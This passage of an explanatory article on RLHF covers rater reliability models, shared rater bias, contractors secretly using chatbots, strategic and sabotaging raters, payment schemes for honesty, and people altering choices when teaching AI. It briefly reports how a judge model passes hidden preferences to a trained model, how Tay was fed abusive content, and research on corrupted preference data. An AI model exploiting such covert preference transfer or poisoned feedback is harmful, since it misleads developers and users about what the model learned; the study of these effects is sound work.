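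The gain was much smaller with real people. Chen and colleagues collected 12,728 comparisons from 624 online workers, who judged which of two passages was harder to read. At its best setting, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for plain Bradley–Terry. Most of the workers were good at the task, which left little to correct. Crowd-BT is still used as a baseline, for instance in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026).

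### Estimating reliability while training a language model

Most public preference datasets keep one label per comparison, so a rater often can't be compared with others on the same item. A language model can provide a label to compare against instead, because it learns from many similar items what the label probably should have been.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, built the Crowd-BT formula into preference training. If the model being trained currently gives the chosen answer a probability p of being truly better, and the rater's reliability is η, the probability that the label is correct is

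w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

Training then counts the label as a vote of size w for the chosen answer and 1 − w for the rejected one. If η is 0.8 and the model gives the chosen answer a 5% chance, w is 0.17, so the label counts mostly as a vote for the rejected answer. The rater's new reliability is the average w across their labels.

Cao and colleagues added this to direct preference optimisation and three related methods, using the models Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. It generally improved on the standard versions, by up to 7 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares answers. They also report gains on MultiPref, whose labels come from several real raters. Their proof that the method recovers true reliability assumes that the model's preferences already match the true ones. In practice they won't, and the method can give less weight to a rater who corrects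 one of the model's mistakes.

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, use a similar approach for tasks with a fixed list of K labels. They treat each rater as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess:

P(label) = e × (model's probability of that label) + (1 − e)/K,

where e is the rater's reliability, from 0 to 1. They tested REALM on small Flan-T5 language models with real crowdworkers' labels, comparing it with ordinary training on the noisy labels and, where items had several labels, with majority vote and Dawid–Skene.

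With one label per comment, a 250-million-parameter model trained to identify personal attacks in Wikipedia comments reached 92.4% accuracy with REALM and 84.7% with ordinary training. When the researchers kept every label, REALM reached 93.5% and Dawid–Skene 91.6%. REALM also came first on the two other datasets where raters varied in quality, but it made no real difference on a fourth, labelled by trained raters of similar quality. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary data, because the researchers built the varied datasets from the workers who agreed most and least with the correct labels. For the personal attacks dataset, they used 150 workers from each end of a pool of 4,048.

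In simulations with three raters, REALM ranked the raters correctly in all 15 tests. On tasks with three or more options, it gave raters who were right 90% of the time an estimated reliability, e, between 0.81 and 0.99. With only two options, it gave equally accurate raters an e between 0.28 and 0.44. A random guess between two options is right half the time, so each label is weaker evidence of whether the rater is guessing. Nearly all preference data has only two options, but Ghiasvand and colleagues did not test REALM on preference comparisons.

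In the two-option test, the raters whom the researchers call "near-random" are right only 10% of the time, so they are in fact reversed: they usually pick the wrong option. REALM's formula can't represent a reversed rater, because its lowest setting, e = 0, is a coin flip, so it discards votes that Crowd-BT could reverse and use. The reversed raters also help explain the paper's largest gain, on the physical-reasoning test PIQA. With two of the three raters reversed, ordinary training brought the largest model to 26%, well below chance, while REALM reached 76%.

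*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, by Huang, Zong and colleagues, proposes Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, which also uses consensus. The method estimates each rater's reliability, infers the true preferences, and gives pairs with strong agreement more influence in training. Huang and colleagues report that it outperforms widely used RLHF methods on alignment benchmarks. Favoring consensus makes sense if disagreement comes from mistakes. But Zhang and colleagues traced most contested pairs to matters such as length, layout and ambiguous requests, and giving those pairs less influence doesn't teach a chatbot how to handle such cases.

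A single reliability figure per rater also doesn't account for expertise, since the same person can be reliable on one pair and not on another. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, instead estimate an error probability for each pair from the answers' length, how improbable the text is under the model, and how clearly the model separates the two answers. These features don't depend on which answer the rater chose, so the method can learn that people make more mistakes on long answers, but not that their mistakes favour the longer one.

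### Choosing whom to ask

Developers can also use reliability estimates before collecting ratings, to decide who should judge what. A majority vote of about 40 independent raters who are each right 60% of the time is about as accurate as one rater who is right 90% of the time. An expert with that accuracy who charges 20 times as much per rating would therefore cost about half as much as the 40 raters. Crowd-BT includes a procedure that picks the next pair and the rater to judge it. On the reading task, it reached 90% of the best accuracy for 3% of the labelling cost.

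*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) extends this to a system that has to act while it learns. At each step it either acts and earns a reward it can't see, or pays to ask a chosen rater to compare two items. It plans several steps ahead and asks when the answer is likely to improve later choices by more than the question costs. An earlier version of the idea, *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), required the raters' rationality to be known in advance. The later paper also shows how to estimate it from the raters' choices.

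They simulated a system that recommends conference papers to a student and can consult three professors. One professor answers at random (β = 0), one almost at random (β = 0.01), and one almost perfectly (β = 50). The only penalty for asking was a day without a recommendation. The system earned more reward when it could choose which professor to ask than when the professor was picked at random, in which case it typically failed to identify the best conference.

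It also earned more than systems that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped, but that comparison was less fair. Those systems relied on the middle professor, who picks the better of two paper types 3 points apart less than 51% of the time.

A less accurate rater can be more informative than a more accurate one. A professor with β = 50 picks the better type almost every time, whether it is better by 1 point or 3. A professor with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time when the gap is 1 point and 82% when it is 3, so the system can estimate the gap from repeated answers if it has a good estimate of β and can ask often enough. The size of the gap matters when each conference offers a different mixture of good and bad papers.

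Freedman and colleagues also simulated a vaccine trial in which the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests of varying price and accuracy. A method that never tested anyone scored slightly higher on average than active selection, probably because it avoided the cost of testing, but it never identified the best vaccine.

### When most raters share a bias

These methods mostly assume that raters make independent errors and that there is one right answer. The Dawid–Skene formula, as given in the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, relies on independence when it multiplies the raters' probabilities together. If ten raters who are each right 60% of the time all give the same answer, the formula gives odds of 58 to 1 in its favour. But if all ten took the answer from the same web page, they provide only as much evidence as one rater, and the odds should be 1.5 to 1.

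Shared errors also distort the reliability estimates. Suppose five raters compare many pairs of answers. The more confident answer is the more accurate one in half the pairs and the less accurate one in the other half. Two raters check the facts and pick the more accurate answer 90% of the time. The other three can't check the facts and pick the more confident answer 90% of the time, so they are right 50% of the time.

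Any two raters from the same group agree on 82% of pairs, and two from different groups agree on 50%. These rates don't show which group is right. Treating "more confident" as the true label explains the votes of three raters, compared with two for "more accurate". Dawid–Skene therefore infers labels that follow confidence, and wrongly estimates that the three raters who favour confidence are more reliable than the two who favour accuracy.

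| Raters | True reliability | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Three who favour confidence | 50% | 90% |
| Two who check the facts | 90% | 50% |

An accuracy estimate of 50% gives a rater zero weight, so the two accurate raters no longer affect the result. The labels are then worse than under a simple majority vote, where those two raters sometimes decide the outcome.

| How the developer combines the votes | Correct when the confident answer is accurate | Correct when it is not | Correct overall |
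|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 99% | 22% | 61% |
| Estimated reliability | 97% | 3% | 50% |
| True reliability | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With three accurate raters and two biased ones, the same algorithm would estimate the reliabilities correctly. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, point out that Crowd-BT treats biased raters as random, with an η near 0.5. It does so only when the biased raters are outnumbered or their biases differ.

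Training a language model while estimating the raters' reliability may not help. A model can probably learn to recognise confident wording more easily than it can learn which claims are true. Labels from raters biased towards confident wording would then be easier to predict, so methods such as RE-PO and REALM would score those raters as reliable.

Test questions can reveal the bias only if they include pairs in which the confident answer is wrong. On pairs where the confident answer is right, the biased raters score 90%, the same as the accurate raters.

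Bugakova and colleagues correct for biases that the developer can name in advance. Their model, factorBT, estimates how often each rater responds to the answers themselves and how often to an irrelevant feature, such as which answer appears on the left of the screen. It discounts the second kind of response without discarding the rater. This works for screen position, which has nothing to do with quality. Length is harder to handle, because some raters prefer long answers for their useful detail, and a developer who lists length as irrelevant would discount that preference too.

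### When raters want different things

Freedman and colleagues assume that all their raters share the same values, and leave open how to combine values that differ. When values do differ, weighting by reliability can badly misrepresent some raters. In the earlier example, 60 raters found a toast with a religious joke slightly funnier and 40 found it insulting. If raters split this way on many such toasts, Crowd-BT can fit the votes by scoring the 60 as reliable and the 40 as reversed. It then counts the objections as votes for the joke, which hides the 40% disagreement that plain Bradley–Terry preserved.

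The damage can also affect questions that have a right answer. Suppose 100 raters are each right on 90% of factual comparisons. On other pairs, which differ only in length, 60 of them always prefer the shorter answer and 40 always prefer the longer one. If each kind makes up half the pairs, the inferred labels follow the majority's preference for shorter answers. The majority then matches the labels 95% of the time and the minority 45%, which is worse than chance. The algorithm therefore gives the minority's factual judgements a slightly negative weight, although they are as accurate as the majority's.

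Ghiasvand and colleagues limit REALM to differences in reliability, but they describe two other methods that keep each rater's view separate. In 2022, Davani and colleagues trained models to predict each rater's label separately, and these outperformed models trained on majority votes. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed the same year, lets a developer choose the mix of raters whose predicted judgements will count. For the toasts, such a model could predict that most people would laugh and that many religious people would object. The developer would still have to decide how many religious people to put on the jury, but that choice would be visible.

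Training a separate model for each rater requires a record of who gave which label, and enough labels from each person to learn that person's views. If a rater carelessly answers at random, the model only reproduces that randomness. Repeating questions can help distinguish these raters from people with a settled minority view.

A developer who can sort the questions by type can use both approaches. In the example with 100 raters, estimating reliability from the factual pairs alone would give every rater the same estimate, 90%. The 60–40 split on length would then remain in the data as a difference in taste, and the developer could let users choose how long their answers are.

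## Careless, strategic and hostile raters

Methods for estimating reliability assume that raters report what they think, even when they are wrong, but some raters don't. They may guess or ask a chatbot to save effort, exaggerate to pull the result towards what they want, or pick bad answers on purpose. Better pay might make a careless rater work harder, but it may not change the behaviour of someone who wants the training to fail.

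### Raters who let a chatbot do the work

OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to use AI for their rating work, and Cox found several who had lost their jobs for doing so. One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another, who had received a termination letter, said they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. The recruiting company Mercor said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

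The contractors who review other people's work check for AI use by looking for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots, and very fast completion. Their instructions are to judge the overall pattern and not to explain their suspicions, since explaining them would make AI use easier to hide. They are not allowed to use AI detectors such as GPTZero, which one document calls "not reliable".

An unreliable detector could get honest people fired. Suppose that chatbots wrote 10% of 1,000 reviews, and that a detector catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 105 reviews, including 45 written by people. The 60% is realistic for an older detector on an unfamiliar task. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) tried GPTZero on ten summaries they had made with ChatGPT, and it caught six.

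That test was part of an early attempt to measure AI use among online workers. In June 2023 the researchers paid 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a detector just for this task and checked its results against records of typing and pasting. They estimated that workers had used AI for 33–46% of the 46 summaries.

A month later, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated AI use at around 30% on Prolific. Asking workers directly not to use AI, and showing them the abstract they had to summarise as an image they couldn't copy, cut the rate from 28% to 16%. But blocking copy and paste also removes a useful sign of AI use. The AI-written summaries kept more of the abstracts' key terms than the human ones but were also more alike.

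More recently, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reported a survey run between August 2025 and March 2026. Of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. They relied on much the same signs as OpenAI's reviewers, with 28 mentioning an AI-like style and 28 mentioning unusually fast work. The true rate may be higher, since people can report only the cases they notice. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

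All these figures come from writing tasks, where a chatbot saves more effort than it does on a choice between two answers. But chatbot use is harder to detect when a rater only clicks on A or B, because reviewers can see just the choice and how long it took. On Project Lily, contractors write critiques as well as scores, so reviewers have more to check.

### What a reward model learns from another model's ratings

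A chatbot's rating can be better than the rater's own. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed with human annotators more than a group of 165 online workers did. The models agreed with the annotators more when the annotators agreed with each other. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) reports that AI ratings pass for human ones more easily when the task is rating films than when it is fact-checking.

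Even so, a developer who unknowingly buys AI ratings may count one opinion many times. Suppose people are evenly split between two answers, and 30% of raters ask the same chatbot, which always picks the longer answer. The longer answer then gets 65% of the votes instead of 50%. The inferred reward gap is 0.62, and with τ at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 3.4.

Even when these raters are a minority, agreement statistics can make them look more reliable than careful raters. Suppose three careful people are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, and two other raters submit the verdicts of a chatbot that is right 70% of the time. The two chatbot users always agree with each other, so their average agreement with the other four raters is 72%, compared with 65% for each careful person.

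The reward model may also learn the chatbot's preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and AI judges preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time, and gave such features more weight than people did. Training can pass these preferences on. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on a simple rule that preferred the larger model's answer. The paper suggests that GPT-4o's bias towards length is the likely cause.

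A rater who uses ChatGPT to judge ChatGPT's answers adds another possible bias, because AI judges often appear to favour their own output. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions where the judge's own answer was the worse of two, then swapped it for another model's equally poor answer. On one set of everyday requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39% chance of being better, only 7 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Gemma 2 9B gave its own a 44% chance, 23 points more than it gave other models'. Much of the apparent favouritism therefore came from judges' uncertainty on hard questions, but some of it was real.

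*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) also found that judges wrongly preferred their own answers mainly on tasks they did badly. Letting the judge reason at length reduced the problem in its experiments, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence that reasoning helped after their correction. Raters are most tempted to ask a chatbot about hard questions, where the chatbot's verdict is least trustworthy.

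Scores can even carry preferences unrelated to the text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small language models write lists of invented syllables or numbers. The lists were scored by a judge built from the same model and made to prefer one animal. The model in training was never given the judge's instructions, yet in 17 of 48 settings its preference shifted detectably towards the judge's animal, compared with a run whose judge preferred another. In one of these settings, the shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. Kim and Choi also found that judges that favoured rude or harsh answers could pass on those preferences.

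Kim and Choi detected no transfer of animal preferences when the judge came from a different model family. A contractor who secretly uses ChatGPT to produce ratings for training a related model is closer to the same-family case. But Kim and Choi used the judge's scores directly as the reward, whereas a contractor's ratings are combined with many other people's to train a reward model, which may weaken or remove the effect.

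Even when chatbots are banned, AI can still influence raters if the rating software suggests answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to label the themes in recorded conversations, some with AI suggestions and some without. Those who saw suggestions were no faster but felt more confident, and their labels moved towards the AI's. The AI then scored better when the researchers tested it against those labels. About 12% of answers to the comprehension checks were wrong, with no significant difference between the groups, so the checks did not reveal the AI's influence.

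### Raters who exaggerate

A rater can work carefully and still misreport. Suppose five people score how cautious a chatbot should be, and their honest answers are 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. The developer uses the mean, 50. If the last rater reports 100 instead of 60, the mean moves to 58, much closer to the 60 that rater wants. The rater who wants 40 can retaliate by reporting 0, which returns the mean to 50 but leaves two of the five scores false.

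Using the median, the middle score, removes this incentive. The median stays at 50 whether the last rater reports 60 or 100, and a report below 50 could only pull it down, away from what that rater wants. The other raters can't gain by misreporting either, provided that each person wants the result as close as possible to their own honest score.

Exaggerated scores have little effect on the median because it doesn't depend on how far any score lies from the middle, but this also means it doesn't reflect sincere strong feelings. In the earlier example of a toast with a religious joke, the mean value is −3.4, but the median is +1 because most people slightly prefer the joke, so choosing by the median would select the toast that does more harm.

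Raters who only choose between two answers can also exaggerate. With the clumsy third toast (C) in the dataset, the toast without the joke (B) averaged 70% of the votes and the toast with it (A) averaged 60%. If 21 of the 60 raters who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 59.5% and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warned about this kind of misreporting under the Borda count.

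### The cost of making honesty the best policy

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examine raters who want to influence the final policy. Each rater compares a fixed set of outputs before training starts. Raters give their own weights to known features, such as length or warmth, and value each output by the weighted sum. They can misreport by answering as if their weights were different. The developer wants the policy with the highest average value to the raters. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

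Their example, put here in terms of a chatbot, has one rater who values only accuracy and another who values only warmth. Answer A has 0.5 points of each, and answer B has 0.75 points of accuracy and no warmth. If both raters report honestly, A totals 1 and B totals 0.75, so the chatbot gives answer A. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the chatbot gives answer B. The first rater gains 0.25 points and the second loses 0.5.

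With more raters, one dishonest person can do much more damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single rater can make the result of a recent method, which maximises the raters' total value, almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody.

Making a method fully strategyproof can also make its results much worse. Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, give k raters as little as 1/k of the average value that the best policy would give them, however much data it has. With 40 raters, that is 2.5%. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. In the first case everyone else may want the opposite of what that rater wants, and in the second both options may be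 worthless.

Kleine Buening and colleagues escape this result by assuming that the policy can adjust every feature independently, like separate dials. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, then works as follows:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons alone.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights for each rater, since the estimates are uncertain.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, for every combination of plausible weights.
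4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can still let a rater gain by lying. The limit on this gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The comparisons must also cover the full range of behaviour the policy could adopt. With enough raters and comparisons, the method approaches the best policy.

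That last guarantee depends on the median weight approaching the average weight, which happens when raters' views are spread evenly around the middle. It would not happen if raters split as they did over the first two toasts. The assumption about independent dials is also doubtful for a chatbot, which can't make an answer shorter without leaving something out. The results are theorems for rewards that add up known features, and the paper contains no test with real raters. It also takes strategic raters as given, without estimating how common they are. One contractor among thousands has little influence over the result and may care more about passing review.

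### Raters who want the training to fail

One contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, told Cox about sometimes deliberately choosing the worst response to sabotage training, and at other times choosing at random without paying attention. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. This is one anonymous account, so it doesn't show how common sabotage is.

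The contractor's doubts are reasonable if many people judge similar items. Suppose honest raters pick the better answer 73% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 1. If one rater in 100 reverses every choice, the inferred gap falls to 0.98, and if ten do, it falls to 0.78. A single saboteur has more influence in a dataset like Anthropic's from 2022, where about 20 workers supplied most of the labels.

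A rater who chooses at random half the time and deliberately picks the worse answer the other half will be right on only 25% of comparisons with a known answer. A few dozen test questions would expose this, unless the rater recognises them and answers them correctly.

Members of the public face less screening than contractors. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from conversations. Users fed it racist and abusive remarks, Tay began to post similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day, blaming a coordinated attack. Some of the worst posts repeated what users had told Tay to repeat, so it is unclear how much Tay had learned from its users. Tay predates RLHF for chatbots, but hostile people can supply training data to any system that learns from the public. Researchers have since studied how deliberately corrupted preference data could affect RLHF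 and how to make training more resistant to it.

### Paying for honesty without an answer key

A developer can try to pay raters more for careful, honest work than for guessing. This is easy when somebody knows the right answer. When nobody does, the developer can base each rater's pay on what other raters say.

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, scores a rater's report by how well it predicts another rater's report. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) explains that the developer must know in advance how one rater's opinion predicts another's. Suppose raters mark answers "good" or "bad". If one rater finds an answer good, there is a 90% chance that a second rater will too. If the first finds it bad, there is still a 60% chance that the second will find it good, because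 most answers are good and some errors are easy to miss.

The developer turns each report into the matching prediction, picks a second rater at random, and pays, for example,

1 − 2 × (outcome − prediction)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the second rater says "good" and 0 if they say "bad". In dollars, the payments are:

| First rater's report | Second rater says "good" | Second rater says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
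| "Good" (prediction 0.9) | $0.98 | −$0.62 |
| "Bad" (prediction 0.6) | $0.68 | $0.28 |

A rater who finds an answer bad still expects the second rater to say "good" 60% of the time, so a simple bonus for agreement would tempt the first rater to say "good" too. Under peer prediction, this rater earns an average of $0.52 by saying "bad" and $0.34 by saying "good", because a false "good" sometimes loses $0.62. A rater who finds the answer good earns an average of $0.82 by saying "good" and $0.64 by saying "bad". Each rater therefore earns the most on average by being honest, as long as the others are honest.

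Reading carefully can earn a rater little extra money. If the other raters are honest, one who marks everything "good" without reading earns $0.75 per item, compared with $0.78 for an honest rater. The developer may have to multiply all the payments by some factor to make careful reading worth the effort.

Collusion is a more serious problem. If all the raters agree to mark everything "good", each earns $0.98 and the developer learns nothing. Kong and colleagues show how to change the payments so that honesty pays more than any other stable arrangement when raters have only two possible reports, but the developer still has to know how raters' opinions are related.

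Another rule needs less advance knowledge but requires each rater to judge several items. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) describes a version that rewards two raters for agreeing on the same item and penalises them for agreeing across different items. Raters who mark everything "good" agree 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. Honest raters in the example agree 83% of the time on the same item and 76% of the time across different items, so they earn the difference, about 0.07.

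| What raters do | Peer prediction | Agreement on the same item minus agreement across items |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges honestly | $0.78 | $0.07 |
| Everyone marks everything "good" | $0.98 | $0.00 |
| Everyone copies the same chatbot | $0.88 | $0.24 |

The last row assumes that the chatbot marks answers "good" as often as people do. Raters who use it agree with each other on every shared item, so they earn more than honest raters under both rules. They don't need to coordinate, because each can use the same chatbot separately. Raters who can't check the facts could also earn well if they all judged answers by how confident they sound.

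The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, doesn't require the developer to know how opinions are related. It asks each rater for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer earns more when it is more common than raters predicted:

log(actual share of raters giving the answer / predicted share),

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

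Suppose 30% of raters find an error in a chatbot's answer and mark it "bad". They predict that 40% of raters will do the same, while the others predict 10%. The geometric average of the predictions is about 15%, so "bad" is twice as common as predicted and scores 0.68. "Good" is slightly less common than predicted and scores -0.13. People usually expect their own opinion to be more common than others expect it to be. An honest rater therefore expects the group to underestimate how many people share their opinion, so they do best by reporting it. This lets an informed minority score higher than the majority, but if nobody has spotted the error, the scores can't reveal it.

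According to Kong and colleagues, Prelec's guarantee requires an infinite number of raters. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, study a large class of payment rules that work without advance knowledge of raters' opinions. They prove that no rule in this class can pay strictly more for honesty than for every scheme in which raters agree to swap the labels, saying "good" whenever they mean "bad". A few test questions would reveal such a swap, but the developer would have to know the answers to them.

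Payment rules also depend on raters having an opinion worth reporting. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that if a rater's opinion is unrelated to the report that determines their pay, giving the same answer every time pays at least as well as answering honestly. This could easily happen when raters score a trivial response, such as a chatbot's "hello".

Raters may not respond to the incentives even when the mathematics is correct. Kong and colleagues describe an experiment on Mechanical Turk in which people told the truth more often for a flat fee than under peer prediction. The task took almost no effort, and the researchers told participants the payments without explaining that honesty was a stable choice, so the result may not carry over to difficult ratings.

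These rules offer less protection against strategic and hostile raters. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) points out that work on such payments assumes people care only about what they earn, not about how anyone uses their answers. Someone who wants a chatbot to favour a political cause, or to fail, may accept lower pay to influence its training.

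## People who know they are teaching a machine

Raters who guess, exaggerate or sabotage hide what they think. Well-meaning people also change their choices when they know a machine will learn from them, and a developer who treats those choices as ordinary behaviour will misread them.

### Giving up money to teach an AI fairness

Some of the clearest evidence comes from the ultimatum game, a standard bargaining experiment. One player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

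Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had people on Prolific accept or reject 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers were labelled as coming from an AI and half as coming from another person. The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. The first group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the second, and about as many of the fair ones.

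Participants gave up very little by rejecting an offer. They received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost them 15 cents, or about 0.6 cents on average. They also had a selfish reason to reject, because the later session would pay 15% and a fairer AI would make them better offers.

In a second experiment, the researchers told 107 people that only other participants would face the AI. Another 127 expected to face it themselves, and a control group of 101 heard nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, with no detectable difference between the two. The published test statistics imply a gap of 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations from the control group, compared with about 0.4 in the first experiment. This time the training groups also rejected more fair offers, mainly those of $4.

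People therefore didn't need a personal benefit to change their behaviour, and may not have needed anyone to benefit. According to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, the results were similar when participants believed nobody in the study would meet the AI. A wish to help others can't easily explain that. Perhaps the mention of training makes people think about how one ought to behave. The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam on the screen, and people who feel watched may stick more closely to their principles. The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives, and in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool cautioned that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

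The change in behaviour can outlast the training. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. Participants who had trained an AI kept up their new behaviour when they later played again, even though they had learned that their responses would no longer train anything. Treiman and colleagues call this a habit, though some people may have wanted to be consistent. Either way, a developer can't count on people returning to their ordinary behaviour when told that training has ended.

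In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) asked whether people work out the consequences or follow their intuition when they train an AI. In three experiments, the AI learned to respond to offers instead of making them. If it learned to accept $2 out of $10, a participant who later made it an offer could keep $8. Accepting unfair offers therefore paid participants both immediately and in the later session. Participants rejected them anyway, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of intuition. The result is good evidence against calculated self-interest but weaker evidence for intuition, because someone who had thought hard and wanted a fair AI would also have rejected the offers.

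### From bargaining to rating text

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites the bargaining experiments as evidence that annotators sometimes override their own judgement to teach a model good norms. But the participants were accepting or refusing small sums of money, not rating a chatbot's answers, and they had a reason to take the money that was unrelated to training. A paid rater has no ordinary behaviour to change for the sake of training, because training is the purpose of the job. The experiments more closely resemble the situation of a user who picks one of two answers for their own purposes and knows that the choice will train the system.

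Paid raters can still differ in whose preferences they report, because their instructions often leave that open. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a sarcastic reply for themselves and vote for it, so the inferred reward gap in its favour is 0.41. If a quarter of that 60% instead vote for the polite reply because they don't want a chatbot to be sarcastic with strangers, support for sarcasm falls to 45% and the gap becomes −0.20. The raters are honest in both cases, but the first gap reflects only what they prefer for themselves, while the second also reflects how some of them want a chatbot to treat other people.

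Knowing that they are teaching a machine probably changes people's judgments most when they have a view about how machines should behave. In the first bargaining experiment, this knowledge changed how people responded to unfair offers but not to other offers. By analogy, it would probably shift ratings of answers involving flattery, rudeness or politics more than ratings of a bread recipe.

### Showing and doing

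Teachers also choose actions based on what a learner will conclude from them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a literal person, who acts to get what they want, from a pedagogic person, who acts to show what they want.

In one example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and tries to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows that the pavement is allowed, and both routes are equally good. A literal person who is allowed on the grass uses it half the time. A pedagogic person who is allowed on the grass always uses it, to show the robot that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

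Suppose the robot starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the grass is allowed. What it should conclude depends on which kind of person it assumes it is watching:

| What the person does | Chance that grass is allowed, if the robot assumes a literal person | Chance if it assumes a pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on the grass | 100% | 100% |
| Keeps to the pavement | 33% | 0% |

A robot that assumes a person is teaching takes their walk on the pavement as proof of a rule against walking on the grass, while a robot that assumes the person is literal takes the same walk as only mild evidence. The first robot becomes certain of a rule that may not exist if the person was literal and just happened to take the pavement, and the second draws a weaker conclusion than it could have if the person was teaching.

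A thumb button raises the same problem. A developer who treats a missing thumbs down as approval is assuming that users are teaching the chatbot. Suppose half of the chatbot's answers to some question are wrong, and nobody presses thumbs down on a correct one. If users marked every error, as diligent teachers would, an answer without a thumbs down would certainly be correct. If they mark only 5% of errors, an unmarked answer still has a 49% chance of being wrong.

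*Showing versus Doing* (Ho and colleagues, 2016) showed that people act differently when they teach. In one of its experiments, which Milli and Dragan describe and whose data they reuse, sixty online workers moved around a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gave eight possible sets of rules. Some workers earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that another person would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would get that person's points as a bonus. The second group more often visited several safe colours, and looped over safe tiles that they had no practical reason to cross again.

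### Which wrong assumption costs more

A developer often can't tell whether someone is teaching. Milli and Dragan prove that a teacher whom the robot reads literally does at least as well as a literal person whom the robot reads as a teacher. When the robot reads people literally, a teacher does at least as well as a literal person, because the teacher has adapted to that robot. A literal reading is also the best one for a literal person, so reading that person as a teacher can't work better.

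The proof requires the person and the robot to want the same outcome, and teaching to be at least as effective as ordinary behaviour. The theorem guarantees only that a literal reading has the better worst case. A developer choosing how to read people doesn't choose who those people are, so which reading does better on average still depends on how many of them are teaching and how serious each mistake is.

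Milli and Dragan's tests on the grid data support the literal reading more strongly. As the theorem predicts, the robot inferred the rules least accurately when it read literal people as teachers. More surprisingly, the literal reading did slightly better even for people who were trying to teach, but that difference was not statistically significant.

One reason is that many people don't teach in the way the model predicts. The literal model fit about 90% of the workers who acted for themselves better than the teaching model did, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of those who were meant to teach. When the researchers simulated a group in which 30% of the supposed teachers acted literally, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. The robot that assumed teaching was still more accurate in that simulation,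 so real people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

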